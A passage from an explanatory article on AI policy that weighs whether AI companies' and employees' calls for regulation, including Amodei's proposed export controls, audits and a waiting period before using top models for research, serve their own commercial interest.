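The sale of shares cannot explain the whole movement. In July, well before those reports, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to help develop ways to slow AI down. Nolan notes that it did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories might also benefit from rules that kept newcomers out, since they worked for leading companies, but many would lose if their own employer had to slow down and a rival did not.

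The accusation fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Export controls restrict only China and would help American companies even if AI were perfectly safe. Audits restrict every company but cost small ones proportionally more. A waiting period before a company can use its best model for research would mainly restrict the leading companies, because they have the most capable models and the most to gain from using them. If those companies asked for export controls and audits but resisted a waiting period, the critics would have a strong case. Anthropic has asked for all three, but the waiting period it has adopted is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.
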